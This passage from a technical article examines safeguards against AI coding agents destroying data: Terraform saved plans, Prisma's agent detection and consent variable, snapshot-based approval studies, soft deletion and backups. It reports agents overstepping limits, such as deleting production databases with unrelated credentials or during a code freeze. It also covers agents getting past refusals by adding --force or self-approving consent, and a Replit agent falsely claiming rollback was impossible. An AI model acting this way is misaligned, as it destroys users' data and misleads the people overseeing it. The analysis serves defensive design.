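A dry run suits agents well because its result is plain text that goes into the prompt, so an agent can compare the listed changes with its task before going on. But nothing makes the agent do this, and `rm` has no dry-run option. The real run can also differ from the dry run. If a dry run of `rsync` lists three files for deletion and another program then empties the source directory, the real run works out a new list and may delete forty.

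### Terraform's saved plan

Terraform can make the list binding. HashiCorp's procedure for automated jobs has four steps:

1. `terraform init -input=false` sets up the working directory.
2. `terraform plan -out=tfplan -input=false` works out the changes and saves them in the file `tfplan`.
3. A person reviews the plan.
4. `terraform apply -input=false tfplan` carries out the changes in the file, without asking.

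Terraform treats passing a saved plan file to `terraform apply` as approval. This approves only the changes in the file, whereas `-auto-approve` approves any changes the command would make. The command's `-json` option, which produces machine-readable output, works only with a saved plan or `-auto-approve`.

The saved plan also goes out of date. kansberry, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, asked on HashiCorp's forum how Terraform decides this. A reply explained that the state, Terraform's record of what exists, carries two labels. The lineage stays the same for the life of the record, and the serial is a number that goes up whenever Terraform saves a new version. The plan file contains both labels from the time of planning. Before applying it, Terraform fetches the latest state and requires:

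`plan lineage = state lineage and plan serial = state serial`

Suppose an agent has to enlarge the storage of a database called `orders`. Its copy of the project is an hour old. While the agent works, a colleague adds a database called `reports` from another copy of the project that shares the same state.

| Time | With `-auto-approve` | With a saved plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:00 | `terraform plan` lists one change, to `orders` | `terraform plan -out=tfplan` lists the same change and records serial 41 |
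| 14:10 | The colleague creates `reports`; the serial becomes 42 | The same |
| 14:20 | The agent runs `terraform apply -auto-approve` | The agent runs `terraform apply tfplan` |
| Result | Terraform makes a new plan, enlarges `orders` and deletes `reports` | Terraform finds 42 instead of 41 and refuses |

In the middle column, Terraform deletes `reports` because it is in the state but not in the agent's files, which normally means that somebody removed it from the project on purpose. The agent previewed its changes but then applied a different plan.

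In the right-hand column, the agent gets the message "Saved plan is stale", much like git's "stale info", and the natural reaction is again to refresh. Refreshing does less harm here because a new Terraform plan lists the deletion of `reports`, whereas `git fetch` lets a guessed lease pass without showing the agent what it is about to overwrite. An agent that reads the new plan can fetch the colleague's files and plan again, but one that runs `plan` and `apply` in a single line, without reading the output in between, deletes `reports` as it would with `-auto-approve`.

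Terraform's check for stale plans can be a nuisance. The user in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)* found that a plan became stale as soon as Terraform began applying it, and stayed stale after the apply failed. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* calls the check low-level because it looks only at whether the state is identical, and suggests comparing the text of the old plan with a new one to see what changed. But a plan that works only once is a fairly good form of consent, because nobody can reuse an earlier approval.

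A more serious gap is that the serial tracks changes to Terraform's record, not to the data. Suppose a plan deletes a database that was empty on Monday. If customers fill it on Tuesday through the company's website, the serial doesn't change, and Terraform deletes the database on Wednesday. The serial also doesn't change when somebody edits settings on the cloud provider's website.

The procedure also depends on a person doing step 3. A team can enforce this with credentials. HashiCorp mentions making the plan with read-only credentials and applying it with others, so an agent could have only the read-only credentials and pass the plan file to a person or a separate system. The approver has to be sure that the approved file is the one that runs, and HashiCorp recommends having only one plan waiting at a time. The file also needs protecting because it contains the full configuration, including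 any secrets. HashiCorp's hosted service can save plans in a similar way.

### Guidance for tools that agents use

clig.dev's rules were written mainly for people, and they turn prompts into flags quite deliberately. A tool should ask questions only if standard input is a terminal. Otherwise it should fail and name the flag to pass, which for a dangerous command is usually `--force`. The guide also observes that people who can't get a command to work often recall it with the up arrow, stick another option on the end and run it again. Agents evidently didn't invent this.

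For severe cases, such as deleting a whole server, clig.dev suggests that the tool ask the user to type the name of the thing being deleted, and that scripts pass the name as `--confirm="name-of-thing"`. This is better because the flag confirms only the deletion of the thing it names. The guide also counts hidden deletions as severe, such as when changing a number in a settings file from 10 to 1 removes nine things.

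Guides written for agents in 2026 mostly treat prompts as obstacles. agentfirstcli, a community guide, recommends that a tool never prompt when it has no terminal or when `CI=true`, a variable that automated build services set. Instead, the tool should use documented defaults or fail at once with an error that lists the missing fields. cli-agent-spec adds that it should fail in under a second and before the command has changed anything. skills.sh's *Agent-Friendly CLI Design Best Practices* lists interactive prompts and the lack of a dry run as faults of tools designed for people. It ranks its 45 rules by "blast radius", but the worst case on that scale is an agent being unable to use a tool at all, not an agent destroying something with it.

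Failing early is good advice for any tool, but these guides illustrate it with harmless omissions, such as a missing name or input file, where the agent should supply the value and carry on. If a tool reports a missing confirmation in the same format, with `--force` as the missing field, the agent may add the flag and carry on in the same way. cli-agent-spec's sample error has a field called `retryable`, and a similar field could mark refusals that need a person's decision. An agent could still ignore that field, but a harness could be programmed to stop when it is set.

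### Previews for commands that have none

Most commands have no plan or dry run, but a wrapper can supply one by running the command on a copy. *ShellVis* (2026) describes `try`, a Linux program that a user puts in front of any command. `try` lists the files that the command changed and then lets the user apply the changes. ShellVis itself does something similar for shell scripts while the programmer writes them, and also shows their output and variables.

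*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and shows the agent the net changes after each command.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, instead preview a command's effects before deciding whether to approve it. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and records the effects. A second model reads a short report of them and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. Their example is `make clean`, which deletes temporary build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that isn't named in the command.

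To test this they built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage. The same approving model did very differently depending on what it had to read:

| What the approving model read | Dangerous tasks ending in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
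| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The prediction prevented slightly more damage, but users would soon turn off a guard that blocks six in ten harmless commands. Observing the effects nearly eliminated these false blocks, but it didn't make up for poor judgement by the approving model. With a weaker approving model, it cut the share of harmless twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, while damage rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

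It also matters who reads the preview and when. With YoloFS, where the agent reviews its own changes after each command, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 runs, and 33 of those ended in damage. When Wu and colleagues ran Caper in the same harness, Claude Code, it left damage in 6.9% of the tasks. The delay was modest, with a median of 3.2 seconds for an approval and about half a second for running an allowed command in the sandbox.

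All of these wrappers preview changes to local files. Restoring a local snapshot can't bring back a table deleted from a remote server, so Caper keeps the network off, which prevents commands from reaching the server. For a cloud database or a shared git branch, the tool or the service itself has to provide the preview, as Terraform does with its `plan` command.

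## Tools that detect an agent, and tools that drop the destructive command

A preview helps only if somebody reads it before going on. Prisma has tried two other ways to stop agents from emptying databases with its `prisma migrate reset` command. In August 2025 it made the command refuse to run for agents it recognised, and in July 2026 it presented a new version of Prisma without the command.

According to Prisma's documentation for version 7, `prisma migrate reset` drops the database, creates a new one with the same name and applies all the project's migrations to it. This gives a developer clean tables when a local test database is cluttered or broken, but on a live database it deletes everything customers have entered.

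### From a prompt to a line in an error message

When the database didn't match what the project's migrations would have produced, which Prisma calls drift, older versions of Prisma printed that they needed to reset the database and that all data would be lost, then prompted for a yes or no. Madden describes this as "one `y` away from disaster". Anyone could also run the reset command directly, and `--force` skipped its confirmation prompt.

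Version 6.5 removed the question but kept the advice to run `prisma migrate reset` in the error text. A user's log from that version, posted on Answer Overflow, shows the command reporting drift because the database had an add-on, `pg_cron`, that wasn't in the migrations. The command then prints the advice and fails. This user had just run a reset, so following the advice would have emptied the database again without removing the drift.

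Prisma was also making the reset easier for agents to use. From version 6.6, its command-line program included an MCP server whose tools included `migrate-reset`, for use on development databases, according to *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations* (2026).

### How version 6.15 detects an agent

Prisma released version 6.15 on 27 August 2025. Burk (2025), in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, says that the program now detects the environment it runs in and recognises the agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit.

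A program can't tell directly whether a person or a model chose a command, so it has to look for traces of the harness. Burk doesn't list the traces Prisma looks for, but environment variables are the obvious candidates, since Gemini CLI and other harnesses set one whenever they run a command. For example, a Rust library documented in docs.rs' *is_ai_agent/lib.rs* checks a proposed standard variable called `AGENT`, then product-specific variables such as `CLAUDECODE` and `CURSOR_AGENT`, and finally files or folders such as `/opt/.devin`.

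Programs inherit environment variables, so this kind of detection still works if an agent runs a project's set-up script and the script contains a Prisma reset. A job on a separate build server normally wouldn't have the variable, even if an agent's push started the job.

The Rust library's own examples use detection to change the output format and print the agent's name, not to refuse anything. Prisma is an ORM, a library that lets a program handle database rows as ordinary objects in its own language. Burk called it the first ORM with this level of protection, which may well be true, but the claim comes from Prisma's own release announcement.

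### Consent that passes through the agent

Suppose Cursor's agent tries to force a reset. Prisma refuses, and the error message identifies Cursor as the caller, as Sundarani (2026), in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database*, reports. Instructions for the agent follow. Prisma's documentation lists what the agent should then do:

1. Explain what it was trying to do.
2. Warn that this irreversibly destroys all data.
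3. Establish whether the database is for development or production.
4. Ask for explicit consent.

If the user agrees, the agent sets the environment variable `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again.

This is much better than a message that ends with `--force`, because it suggests talking to the user, who then hears about the danger before any data is lost. But it depends on two things that Prisma can't enforce.

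The guard works only if Prisma recognises the agent. Otherwise, the agent gets the old behaviour. A reset without a terminal fails with an error message recommending `--force`, and a reset with `--force` empties the database. Burk names six agents that Prisma recognises, and Sundarani's article, last updated in October 2026, names the same six. OpenAI's Codex isn't among them. Both lists are examples, so Prisma may recognise more. Still, somebody has to add each new agent, and a new agent's users have no reason to suspect that the guard is missing.

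The other is the agent's honesty about consent. The agent sets the variable itself, and Prisma has no access to the conversation, so it can't distinguish a reset the user approved from one the agent approved on the user's behalf. Sundarani evidently considers self-approval a real possibility, because the article suggests telling agents to "never self-approve it". An agent working overnight has nobody to ask and should stop, but its harness and its task both give it reasons to continue. Anthropic's staff had already seen Claude Opus 4.6 set a variable whose name contained a threat of dismissal. Setting Prisma's variable without asking would amount to falsely stating that the user had agreed, which might deter a model more than a threat does. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often agents ask first.

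A user's real consent can also be based on a mistake. The Railway user who reset a production database, thinking it belonged to a demo project, would presumably have approved the reset if an agent had asked. The third step in Prisma's list is meant to catch such mistakes, but the agent and the user may be relying on the same wrong settings file.

The guard refuses the command on any database, including throwaway ones that the agent created for the task and may empty. Sundarani wants the agent to show the user the refusal even then. The rule is sound, but it adds to the routine prompts that people stop reading.

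### The shadow database

The loss of 22 tables in July 2026 involved Claude Code, an agent that Prisma had recognised for almost a year. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent was running Claude Opus 5 and used `prisma migrate diff`. The developer complained on Reddit that the database was gone within ten minutes and that weaker models had never done this.

*Improving Prisma Migrate DX with two new commands* (Norman, 2022) introduced `migrate diff` to help with troubleshooting. The command compares two descriptions of a database and prints the difference. Its name doesn't suggest that it deletes anything, but one of the descriptions can be a folder of migrations, and older versions of Prisma have to run the migrations to find out which tables they produce. They run them in a disposable database, called the shadow database, which they wipe at the start of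 every run.

Prisma usually creates and deletes the shadow database automatically. Many hosting services don't allow that, so their customers have to supply the address of a spare database. According to Madden, Supabase, which hosted the 22 tables, is one of these services.

The same mistake appears on the support forum of Railway, another hosting service. azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, gives the command, which in shortened form is:

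`npx prisma migrate diff … --shadow-database-url "<production DB URL>"`

The omitted options make Prisma compare the migrations folder with the schema file. Neither is a live database, so the only address in the command is that of the database Prisma will wipe. Someone checking whether production is up to date could easily think that production's address goes there.

azarapersi wrote "I ran", so this was apparently a person's mistake. The database belonged to a live business and had 66 migrations behind it. yura250292 (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, describes the same accident on 22 May 2026 without saying who or what ran the command. Prisma dropped every table, and the only backup was one that yura250292 had made afterwards, of the empty database. Railway declined to restore either database.

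No guard on the reset command could have been triggered in these cases, because nobody ran a reset or needed `--force`. Extending the 2025 refusal to `migrate diff` would have blocked agents from running a normally harmless command. A confirmation prompt would have appeared on every run that used a shadow database, and the right answer would nearly always have been yes. The program was working normally when it wiped the database, because the address it received was specified as that of a disposable one.

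Checking the database's contents before wiping it might have worked. Migrations mostly create empty tables, so a supposed shadow database full of customer records is suspicious, and Prisma could have refused to wipe it unless the user repeated its name. The check would sometimes be wrong, because some migrations insert rows. Prisma instead chose to do without a shadow database in version 8.

### Adding a column in Prisma 8

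Prisma 8 calls the file that describes the tables the contract. It identifies each version of the contract by a hash computed from the layout that version describes. The database stores the hash of the version it currently matches in a record that Madden calls the marker and newer documentation calls the contract signature. Each migration records its starting and ending hashes. Prisma can therefore plan a migration by comparing two versions of the contract, without connecting to any database.

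Prisma's *How migrations work* uses the example of adding an optional `phone` field to the model `User`, whose rows are in the table `user`. The developer or agent adds a line to the contract and runs `migration plan`. Prisma writes a migration from hash `2d2cec8…` to hash `967cb9f…` whose only operation adds the column. `migration show` prints the SQL for review, and `db migrate` applies it.

The operation comes with two checks. The precheck confirms that `user` has no `phone` column, and the postcheck confirms that it has one of type `text`. Prisma runs the postcheck before anything else, to find out whether the work is already done:

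| `user` before the run | Postcheck | Precheck | What Prisma does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No `phone` column | Fails | Passes | Adds the column and repeats the postcheck |
| `phone` of type `text` | Passes | Not needed | Skips the operation |
| `phone` of another type | Fails | Fails | Stops with an error |

After the last operation, Prisma compares the tables with the contract and only then updates the marker. On PostgreSQL, a failed run leaves the database as it was. On MongoDB, migrations don't run in a transaction, so operations completed before the failure stay in place, and Prisma reports this in the error, according to Prisma's *db migrate*.

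An agent can safely rerun `db migrate` if its connection drops halfway, because Prisma skips what it has already done. Prisma's errors also sort the possible fixes by kind. One kind is a command that fixes the problem by itself, another is an edit to a file, and `user-choice` marks steps that a person has to decide on because they change data or choose between plans. A harness could stop whenever an error includes `user-choice`, but it can't do this when a refusal only names a flag.

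### Dropping the same column

Suppose the team later decides to remove `phone`, when the column is already full of phone numbers. The agent deletes the line from the contract and runs `migration plan`. Prisma labels each operation as additive, widening, data or destructive. Dropping a column is destructive, so Prisma writes no migration until the caller passes either `--delete User.phone` to delete the numbers or `--rename` to keep them in a renamed column.

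This moves consent earlier than in most tools. `db migrate` later runs the destructive operation without a confirmation prompt and prints a warning only after it has finished. This is reasonable if a person reviews the migration before it runs, because the label is in the file and an automated check could hold back anything destructive. But if one agent plans and applies the migration in a single session, nobody else sees it before it runs.

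Madden's claim that a destructive change can't hide inside a migration holds only for operations that Prisma plans. Anyone who writes an operation in raw SQL also chooses its label, so an agent could write a step that deletes rows and label it additive, by mistake or out of haste. A reviewer should read the SQL of such steps and not rely on the label.

For development databases, `db update` changes the database to match the contract without writing a migration. In July 2026, its `-y` flag accepted only the operations in the current plan, but an agent could add the flag before seeing that plan.

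Prisma has since closed that gap. According to Prisma's *db update*, each loss now needs its own flag:

`npx prisma db update --no-interactive --delete User.phone`

Without that flag, a non-interactive run fails with the error `CLI.CONSENT_REQUIRED`. The general `--confirm` flag doesn't replace it. The run also fails if a `--delete` flag matches no actual loss, so an agent can't add several in advance to be safe.

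This is a fairly strict form of itemised approval, but the error still includes the flags to add, and an agent can copy them as easily as it copied `--accept-data-loss`. The difference is that the resulting command names what will be lost. If the agent is connected to the wrong project's database, the error will probably list dozens of tables it has never come across, and the agent has to write out every name to go ahead. The agent might notice, and a person reading the transcript almost certainly would. On PostgreSQL, the broader flag `--delete billing` approves the loss of every model in a group called `billing`, although tables made by hand still need their own flags.

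### What the marker doesn't catch

Madden says a wrong connection string leads to a refusal, because the database won't be at the migration's exact starting point. Prisma's current documentation suggests this is only partly true.

Suppose an agent is meant to remove `phone` from a development database, but the settings file contains production's address. Production is two migrations behind. According to Prisma's *The migration graph*, `db migrate` reads the marker, looks for a chain of migrations from that state to the current contract, and runs them all. Production belongs to the same project, so the command finds a chain and runs both migrations, and production loses its phone numbers. The marker would have stopped the agent if the address had belonged to a different project, or if production had been in a state that the project's migrations don't include.

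Teams can limit the damage by naming a contract version `prod` and always running `db migrate --to prod`, which migrates no further than the version they have approved for production. But the agent has to include that option, and leaving it out produces no error.

The marker also covers only the layout that Prisma last recorded. Before a run, Prisma checks the marker but not the tables, so it may not notice that somebody has changed a table by hand until after the operations have run. Prisma treats a database with tables but no marker as empty, so it would start from the first migration. The prechecks would then make an operation that creates `user` fail if a different `user` table exists, and on PostgreSQL the failed run changes nothing.

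Prisma's newer documentation also mentions policies, which a database can store to record how it may change and which of its data is protected. `db migrate` and `db update` follow these policies. Prisma's client, rather than the database, checks them, so other programs can bypass them.

### Removing a command as a design choice

The advantage of removing a command instead of guarding it is that there is no override flag to print in an error or paste into a script, and Prisma doesn't have to detect whether the caller is an agent. A model trained on text that includes `prisma migrate reset` can still type it, but the command doesn't exist in version 8.

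Developers lose something when the reset command is gone, because they have ordinary reasons to empty a test database. `db update` keeps rows that still fit the contract, so it doesn't replace a reset. People will write their own reset scripts, and Prisma's documentation already explains which of Prisma's own tables such scripts should drop. A home-made script has only the checks its author thought of, perhaps none. An agent that needs an empty database may write one too, and the agent that deleted 48,000 files through Windows junctions used a script it had written itself.

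The best replacement is a disposable database, which never needs to be reset. Sundarani recommends `npx create-db`, which creates a temporary database with its own address and deletes it after 72 hours. An agent running tests can safely destroy this database and create another. Prisma hosts these databases and sells permanent ones, so it stands to benefit from the advice, but any disposable local database would also work.

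Most of the evidence that Prisma 8 is safer comes from Prisma. Outside reports support its account of what was wrong with the older versions. The log on Answer Overflow shows the bad advice, and the incident database and the Railway threads show the shadow database wiping real data. None of these reports tests whether Prisma 8 fixes the problems. A useful trial would give the same agents the same broken migration in Prisma 7 and Prisma 8, each connected to a copy of a full database, and count how many copies keep their data. It should include every way the database could end up empty, because an agent that can't find the reset command may do something worse.

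Many projects haven't moved to Prisma 8. npm, the JavaScript package installer, has installed it by default since late August 2026 (Prisma, 2026), but Prisma's *Overview* still describes version 8 as a release candidate. Version 7, which has the reset command and the shadow database, remains fully supported.

Madden concedes that version 8 also can't stop an agent with the database's credentials from sending a `DROP TABLE` through another program. `db verify` compares the tables with the contract and would report the missing table, but only after the data was lost.

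Madden's answer is a planned service called the Migration Runner, for databases that Prisma hosts. Instead of the database's password, the agent would hold a token that lets it request migrations. On request, the service would test a migration on a copy of the production database. It would back up the real database before running the migration there. Prisma's checks would then be enforced on the server. Until a team has a service like this, the most effective step is to keep the production database's address out of every file the agent can read.

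## Soft deletion, retention periods and undo

With soft deletion, a service lets a destructive command succeed but keeps the data until the retention period ends. The agent gets a success code, so it sees no error message and has no override flag to copy. Backups and change logs offer similar protection for data that a service actually deletes.

How well this works depends on how long the copy lasts, where it is, and who can destroy it.

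### Trash folders and git's reflog

When a user deletes a file in a Linux file manager, the program moves it to a trash folder, usually `~/.local/share/Trash`, and records the original path and time of deletion in a small file. Restoring the file means moving it back. Many desktops have no retention period and keep trashed files until the user empties the trash.

`rm` bypasses the trash, but developers can use a project's instructions to tell an agent to prefer commands that use it, such as `gio trash`. That would help when an agent deletes the wrong project folder, but not when it runs `rm -rf ~/`, as some agents have, because the trash folder is inside the home directory and would be deleted too. Moving files to the trash also doesn't free disk space, so an agent asked to free space has a good reason to empty the trash.

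Git's reflog records where each branch in a clone has pointed, so it works as an undo history for commits. After a bad rebase, a user can find the old tip in the reflog and point a branch at it again. Git keeps reflog entries for 90 days by default, or 30 days for commits that an amend or a rebase has dropped from the branch. Its clean-up command, `git gc`, then deletes data that nothing refers to and that is at least two weeks old. Users can change these periods, and setting them to `now` removes the wait.

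The reflog covers only commits, so it can't restore uncommitted edits. It is also stored in the project's `.git` folder, part of which was lost when 48,000 files disappeared.

### Versions and soft deletion in cloud storage

Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, stores files as "objects" in containers called buckets. It can keep every version of an object, but this versioning is off by default and the bucket's owner must turn it on. According to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*, an ordinary delete request then adds a delete marker as the current version and removes no data. Anyone who requests the object gets a "not found" error, but the older versions stay until somebody deletes them by version ID or a clean-up rule removes them. Deleting a version is permanent, but it requires a separate permission that a team can withhold from an agent.

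Google made the opposite choice. According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, every new bucket keeps deleted and overwritten objects for seven days unless its owner chooses otherwise. The owner can set the period to between 7 and 90 days, or to zero, which turns the feature off. Until the period ends, users can list or restore a deleted object but can't purge it. Objects already deleted stay until their original period ends even if someone then turns soft deletion off, as Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* confirms. But an account that turns it off before deleting objects gets no protection for them.

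BigQuery has a similar feature for tables called time travel. When a statement changes a table, BigQuery writes new copies of the affected storage blocks and keeps the old ones. Users can query the table as it was at any moment in the past seven days, or restore a deleted table. The owner can shorten this window to as little as two days, according to Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe*. BigQuery therefore lets an agent empty a table with `WHERE true`, but the rows remain recoverable for at least two days. Google keeps the data for another seven days after the window closes, during which customers can ask support for access and copy the table back.

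### Point-in-time recovery

Most ordinary databases have no time travel, but they do keep a log of every change, which PostgreSQL calls the write-ahead log. An administrator makes a full copy of the database, called the base backup, and archives the log from then on. To recover the database, the administrator loads the base backup and replays the logged changes in order. PostgreSQL can stop the replay at any point, such as just before an agent's `DELETE`, and produce the database as it was at that moment.

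Hosting companies have automated the procedure. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a recovery window of about four weeks for PostgreSQL and seven days for MySQL. The customer has to turn the feature on, and can't restore to any time before the first base backup. Replit, which hosts apps people build with its agent, turns the feature on for every production database, with a window of seven days.

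Railway restores data to a new database and leaves the old one unchanged. Replit replaces the live data, and warns that a user who restores to too early a point can't then restore to a later one.

### The waiting period for encryption keys

Many companies encrypt their cloud data with a key that AWS holds for them. Deleting the key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, including backups. AWS therefore waits before deleting a key, for 30 days by default and at least 7, and the owner can cancel the deletion at any time during the wait.

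While a key is waiting to be deleted, it doesn't work. This helps because a program that still needs the key fails while the mistake is reversible, and its owner finds out. Soft-deleting a rarely used table gives no such warning. The warning can come late, though, since some services go on using data they have already unlocked. AWS also has no record of how much data a key protects, so neither a person nor an agent can look that up before deleting it.

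| Form of undo | On by default? | Default period | What can end it early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop trash | Yes, but not for `rm` | Often none | Emptying the trash |
| Git's reflog | Yes | 90 days, or 30 for commits the branch has dropped | Expiring the entries by hand |
| S3 versioning | No | No limit | Deleting the old versions |
| Google's soft delete | Yes | 7 days | Deleting the whole project |
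| BigQuery time travel | Yes | 7 days, then 7 more through support | Shortening the window, though not for tables already deleted |
| Replit's point-in-time recovery | Yes | 7 days | Disabling it |
| Railway's point-in-time recovery | No | About 4 weeks (PostgreSQL) or 7 days (MySQL) | Disabling it and deleting the archive |
| Deletion of an AWS key | Yes | 30 days | Nothing shortens it below 7 days |

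### When recovery is possible

Three conditions have to hold:

- A copy exists outside whatever the command deleted.
- The credential that deleted the data can't also purge the copy.
- Somebody notices the loss before the retention period ends.

The first is easy to get wrong because each copy sits inside something larger that can itself be deleted. The trash is in the home directory, and the reflog is in the project folder. Google's soft-deleted objects belong to a project, and soft deletion can't restore them if someone deletes the project. Google suggests putting a lien on the project, which blocks its deletion, or keeping a second copy in another project. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* states that only a dump stored offsite survives deletion of the project or the volume (the cloud disk that holds the database's files).

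Whether an agent can also destroy the recovery copy depends on its permissions. Even the bucket's administrator can't purge deleted data during Google's seven-day retention period, which makes it much stronger protection than the trash or the reflog. Railway's point-in-time recovery is weaker than it looks, because the credential for reading the archive can also write to it, and anyone who can see a restored database's settings can see that credential. An agent debugging the restored copy may well have that access.

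The third condition can be written as

`time of discovery - time of deletion < retention period`

and success codes make it harder to meet. A refusal shows up in the transcript at once, whereas a soft deletion looks like finished work. Suppose an agent clears out a table on 2 March that the company uses only for a report on the last day of the month. By 31 March, a seven-day window has closed, and so has BigQuery's extra week. Railway's four weeks have just run out too. A monthly backup from the end of February would still exist, since Railway's *Backups* gives 89 days as the retention period for those.

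### What an afternoon's mistake costs

Even a prompt recovery can lose data. Suppose an online shop takes two orders a minute and backs up its MySQL database every night at 03:00. At 14:20 an agent runs a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause, which empties the `orders` table. The shop keeps recording new orders in the same table. At 15:05 somebody notices and takes the shop offline.

The shop took 1,360 orders in the 680 minutes between the backup and the deletion, and another 90 in the 45 minutes before the deletion was discovered. Which orders it loses depends on the restore point and on whether the restore replaces the live data.

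| How the shop restores | Orders lost from before 14:20 | Orders lost from after 14:20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nightly backup, replacing the live database | 1,360 | 90 |
| Change log up to 14:19, replacing the live database | 2 | 90 |
| Change log up to 14:19, in a new database | 2 | None, once somebody copies the 90 across |

The staff chose 14:19 because they weren't sure of the exact time. If they find it in the log, they can restore to the second of the deletion and lose almost nothing. If the agent had deleted the whole database server, the two orders might have been permanently lost, because Railway's MySQL service sends its log to the archive once a minute and might not have sent the last part.

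The table also shows why an agent shouldn't restore a database in place as soon as it notices its mistake. Doing so would recover the old orders but permanently delete the new ones. Restoring to a new database takes more work afterwards, but it preserves the evidence and the recent rows.

### What Replit's agent said about rollback

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software. In July 2025, he had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The project was under a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr hadn't realised that the app used one database for both testing and live data.

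The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. In SaaStr's account, it said it had "destroyed all database versions". That was false, and Lemkin's data was restored. The Stack (2025) quotes Replit's documentation, according to which a rollback included database changes.

Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, and Vanlightly, an engineer who writes about software failures, says that Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and recovered the data by running the rollback. A Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. SaaStr says only that the recovery succeeded. The accounts are compatible if Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature, which seems most likely. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "a one-click restore", according to Dhaka Stream.

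SaaStr says the agent "lied", but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have made a confident guess. Either way, a user who believes that deleted data is gone may let the retention period pass without trying to restore the data.

Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and limiting the agent to the development databases by default. It also gave the agent the missing documentation and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Because of the separation, rolling back to a checkpoint now restores the code and the development database but never the production one. A user in Lemkin's position today would need point-in-time recovery to restore the production database.

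### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car-rental firms and kept its database on Railway. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which turned out to hold the production database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, and Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it took nine seconds. Railway's API ran the deletion without asking for confirmation, so the agent did not have to override a refusal.

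The agent used an API token that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete anything. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's write-up of the incident, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the website didn't make the choice obvious. Crane seems to have been wrong about this. But these levels limit where a token works, not what it can do there, so the complaint that a token meant for managing web addresses could also delete databases is still valid.

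Crane could see no recent backup after the deletion, but Railway had a copy that the agent's token hadn't destroyed. Crane wrote that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so they disappeared with it and left only a backup from three months earlier. Railway's current documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" on the website, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters such as a datacentre failure, whether or not the customer has set up backups. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery.

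On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. Reports that PocketOS lost three months of bookings are based on what Crane published about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS was running on the old backup. Crane had spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

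Railway already had a suitable safeguard, but as with MySQL Workbench, it applied only to people using the graphical interface, not to programs. Volumes deleted through Railway's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the API call that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour period to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups. A reply in sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, gives the same history.

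Lemkin and Crane were both misinformed about their chances of recovering their data, Lemkin by the agent and Crane by what the website showed. Anyone in that position should stop the agent from making further changes and ask the hosting company before accepting that the data is gone. Testing a restore beforehand is better still. Railway's guide recommends restoring a dump into a scratch database and recording how long the restore took and how old the dump was, since those numbers indicate how long recovery would take in an emergency and how much recent data would be lost.

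### What Railway's 48 hours don't cover

The new rule wouldn't help if an agent destroyed the same data with SQL. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a single statement in a running database erased a business's bookings, customer records and financial records. The owner cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same treatment. The reply was that Railway's safeguards cover volume deletion, but here the volume was intact and the database had correctly run a valid statement. Without backups set up in advance, Railway couldn't undo it. The wipes through Prisma's shadow database also left the volume in place.

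muckenhammer-create (2026) replaced a volume by accident and learned from a reply in *Production Data Loss* that the 48 hours apply to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones.

Customers can't count on the offsite copies either. In *Volume accidentally overwritten*, posted ten days before the PocketOS deletion, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026) asked whether Railway had any copy of three months of data. Railway's support bot replied that Railway had no snapshots beyond the backups customers configure, which seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's account. Perhaps the bot was wrong, or perhaps Railway doesn't normally use its disaster copies to reverse customers' mistakes. Either way, a customer who needs to undo SQL statements should turn on point-in-time recovery, which can restore the database to its state just before the statement ran.

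### Storage bills and erasure requests

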